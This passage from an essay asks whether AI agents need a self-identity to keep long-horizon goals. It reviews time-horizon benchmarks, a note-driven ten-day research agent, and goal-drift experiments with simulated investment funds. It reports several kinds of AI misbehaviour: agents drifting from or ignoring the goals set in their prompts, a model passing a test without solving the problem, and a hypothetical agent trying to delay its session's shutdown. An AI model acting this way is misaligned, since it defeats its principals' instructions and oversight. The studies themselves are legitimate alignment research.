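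Sixteen hours is two working days for a person, far less time than a degree takes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all software development. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

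In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks.

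Weak identity does not obviously explain these shortfalls. An agent that designs a useless evaluation has kept its goal but done the job badly. The models that succeed at the long software tasks also keep no record between calls, so two days' worth of work can't require lasting memory inside the model. This doesn't mean that these agents lack an identity. Claude Mythos Preview is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might well state its name and role correctly every time.

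### Notes that carry the work

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes how written files kept one agent working for ten days to reproduce a published result about training AI models. A person checked on it once a day. A clock repeatedly woke the session in charge, which read a summary of the project, the plan, the open questions and the person's standing decisions. The session then decided what to do, passed most of the work to other sessions, and updated the summary, which the software required before it could stop.

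The session in charge woke 211 times. Forty-seven times, it lost the text it had been working with and resumed from the files. The agent ran about 40 experiments and reproduced the result.

Some of what the agent wrote down amounts to a self-model, a record of what it had done, which decisions it had to leave to the person, and how it tended to fail. For example, one session stopped while a job it was supposed to watch was still running, which could leave an expensive machine idle. The agent added a rule against this to every later session's instructions. When a session did it again, the rule became a guard in the software that kept sessions from stopping while such a job was running, and the failure didn't recur. The student does something similar when she resolves to ignore her phone, fails, and gives it to a friend.

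But the notes, at least as Nijkamp and colleagues describe them, contain only plans, rules and results, with no description of the kind of agent the system should try to be. The designers also had a session with no memory of the project review the plans and evidence, and it found a way for a model to pass one of the tests without solving the problem. A session that identified with the plan might have been less likely to find it.

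A follower of Korsgaard could still say that this agent is unified in the way she cares about. Its sessions take up one another's plans and decide what to do by an agreed procedure, which is roughly what she thinks makes a nation a state. That seems right, and it supports the modest version of her claim. The stronger version, that pursuing a goal for ten days requires an ideal of oneself, seems hard to defend in this case.

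One successful project, reported by the people who built the system, shows that such agents can succeed, but not how often they fail. The engineers also designed the procedure, so some of the agent's steadiness came from them, just as the chess network's foresight came from Stockfish.

### When agents drift from their goals

Notes can preserve a goal, but an agent can still act against a goal that is in its context. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt made each agent a portfolio manager with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then bought and sold shares for 30 simulated quarters. News stories and e-mails pushed it toward the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

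The researchers compared each agent's investments with and without pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other. The added text made the goal clearer but didn't describe the agent's character.

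Arike and colleagues then made the task harder by requiring the agent to first pursue profits as a means to cutting emissions, notice when it had made enough money, and then switch to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already held.

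The length of the record was apparently not the main reason the other agents drifted. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with one meaningless message of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, the agents became more likely to go wrong as more nonsense appeared under their name. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern they found in their own record, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

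If this explanation is correct, the agents drifted because they acted consistently with their past conduct. They resemble Lecky's pupil, who kept misspelling words because he saw himself as a poor speller. An agent that takes its past conduct as a guide to how it should act will keep a goal only while it has a record of pursuing that goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed practically no drift from the profit goal over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and GPT-5-mini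 did so reliably only when the prompt included an explicit instruction to also reinvest the money tied up in existing shares.

Some models identified the right goal but still pursued it badly. In one version of the experiment, they put all their new money into the right companies but kept shares from the earlier phase. In a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in an emergency department, most models recovered much better, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

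### Which goal, and whether any goal

Menon and colleagues' most revealing test used each model's own record. Each model pursued profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions, and watched it for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

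In nearly every run, the model followed either the profit goal or the emissions goal almost perfectly. Models that ignored the new instructions kept investing toward the old goal as steadily as before. In this experiment, an agent's past conduct affected which goal it pursued but had hardly any effect on whether it pursued one at all.

The same distinction matters when researchers give an agent a new identity. Suppose the museum's program is about to close Iris's session with 300 photographs left to catalogue. If the system prompt defines Iris as this one session, the model might hurry or try to delay the closure. If the prompt defines Iris as the whole system, the model might write a note for the next session and stop. Such a difference would show that the identity had added a goal, such as keeping the session open, or changed how the agent pursued its existing goal, but not that Iris needed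 either identity to go on cataloguing.

An assigned identity doesn't have to make sense to last, either. The essay *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* extends an experiment from *The Artificial Self* in which models rate possible switches from one identity to another. Models given self-contradictory identities sometimes preferred to keep them even when offered coherent ones. The effect was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it didn't disappear. Perhaps models that learned from human writing imitate people's attachment to who they are, whether or not they have anything like Byrnes's Approval Reward. A model's stated preference for an identity doesn't show that the identity leads it to finish tasks.

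To test whether an identity helps an agent keep a goal, researchers would have to remove the identity while keeping the goal, notes and tools the same. The investment experiments didn't do this, because every agent began with the role of portfolio manager. That role is a very thin identity, but it may have helped. A comparison group could receive the same goal and tools from a prompt that never mentioned a manager or used the word "you". If those agents drifted no more than the others over several hundred quarters, that would be strong evidence against the instrumental claim, at least for agents of this kind.
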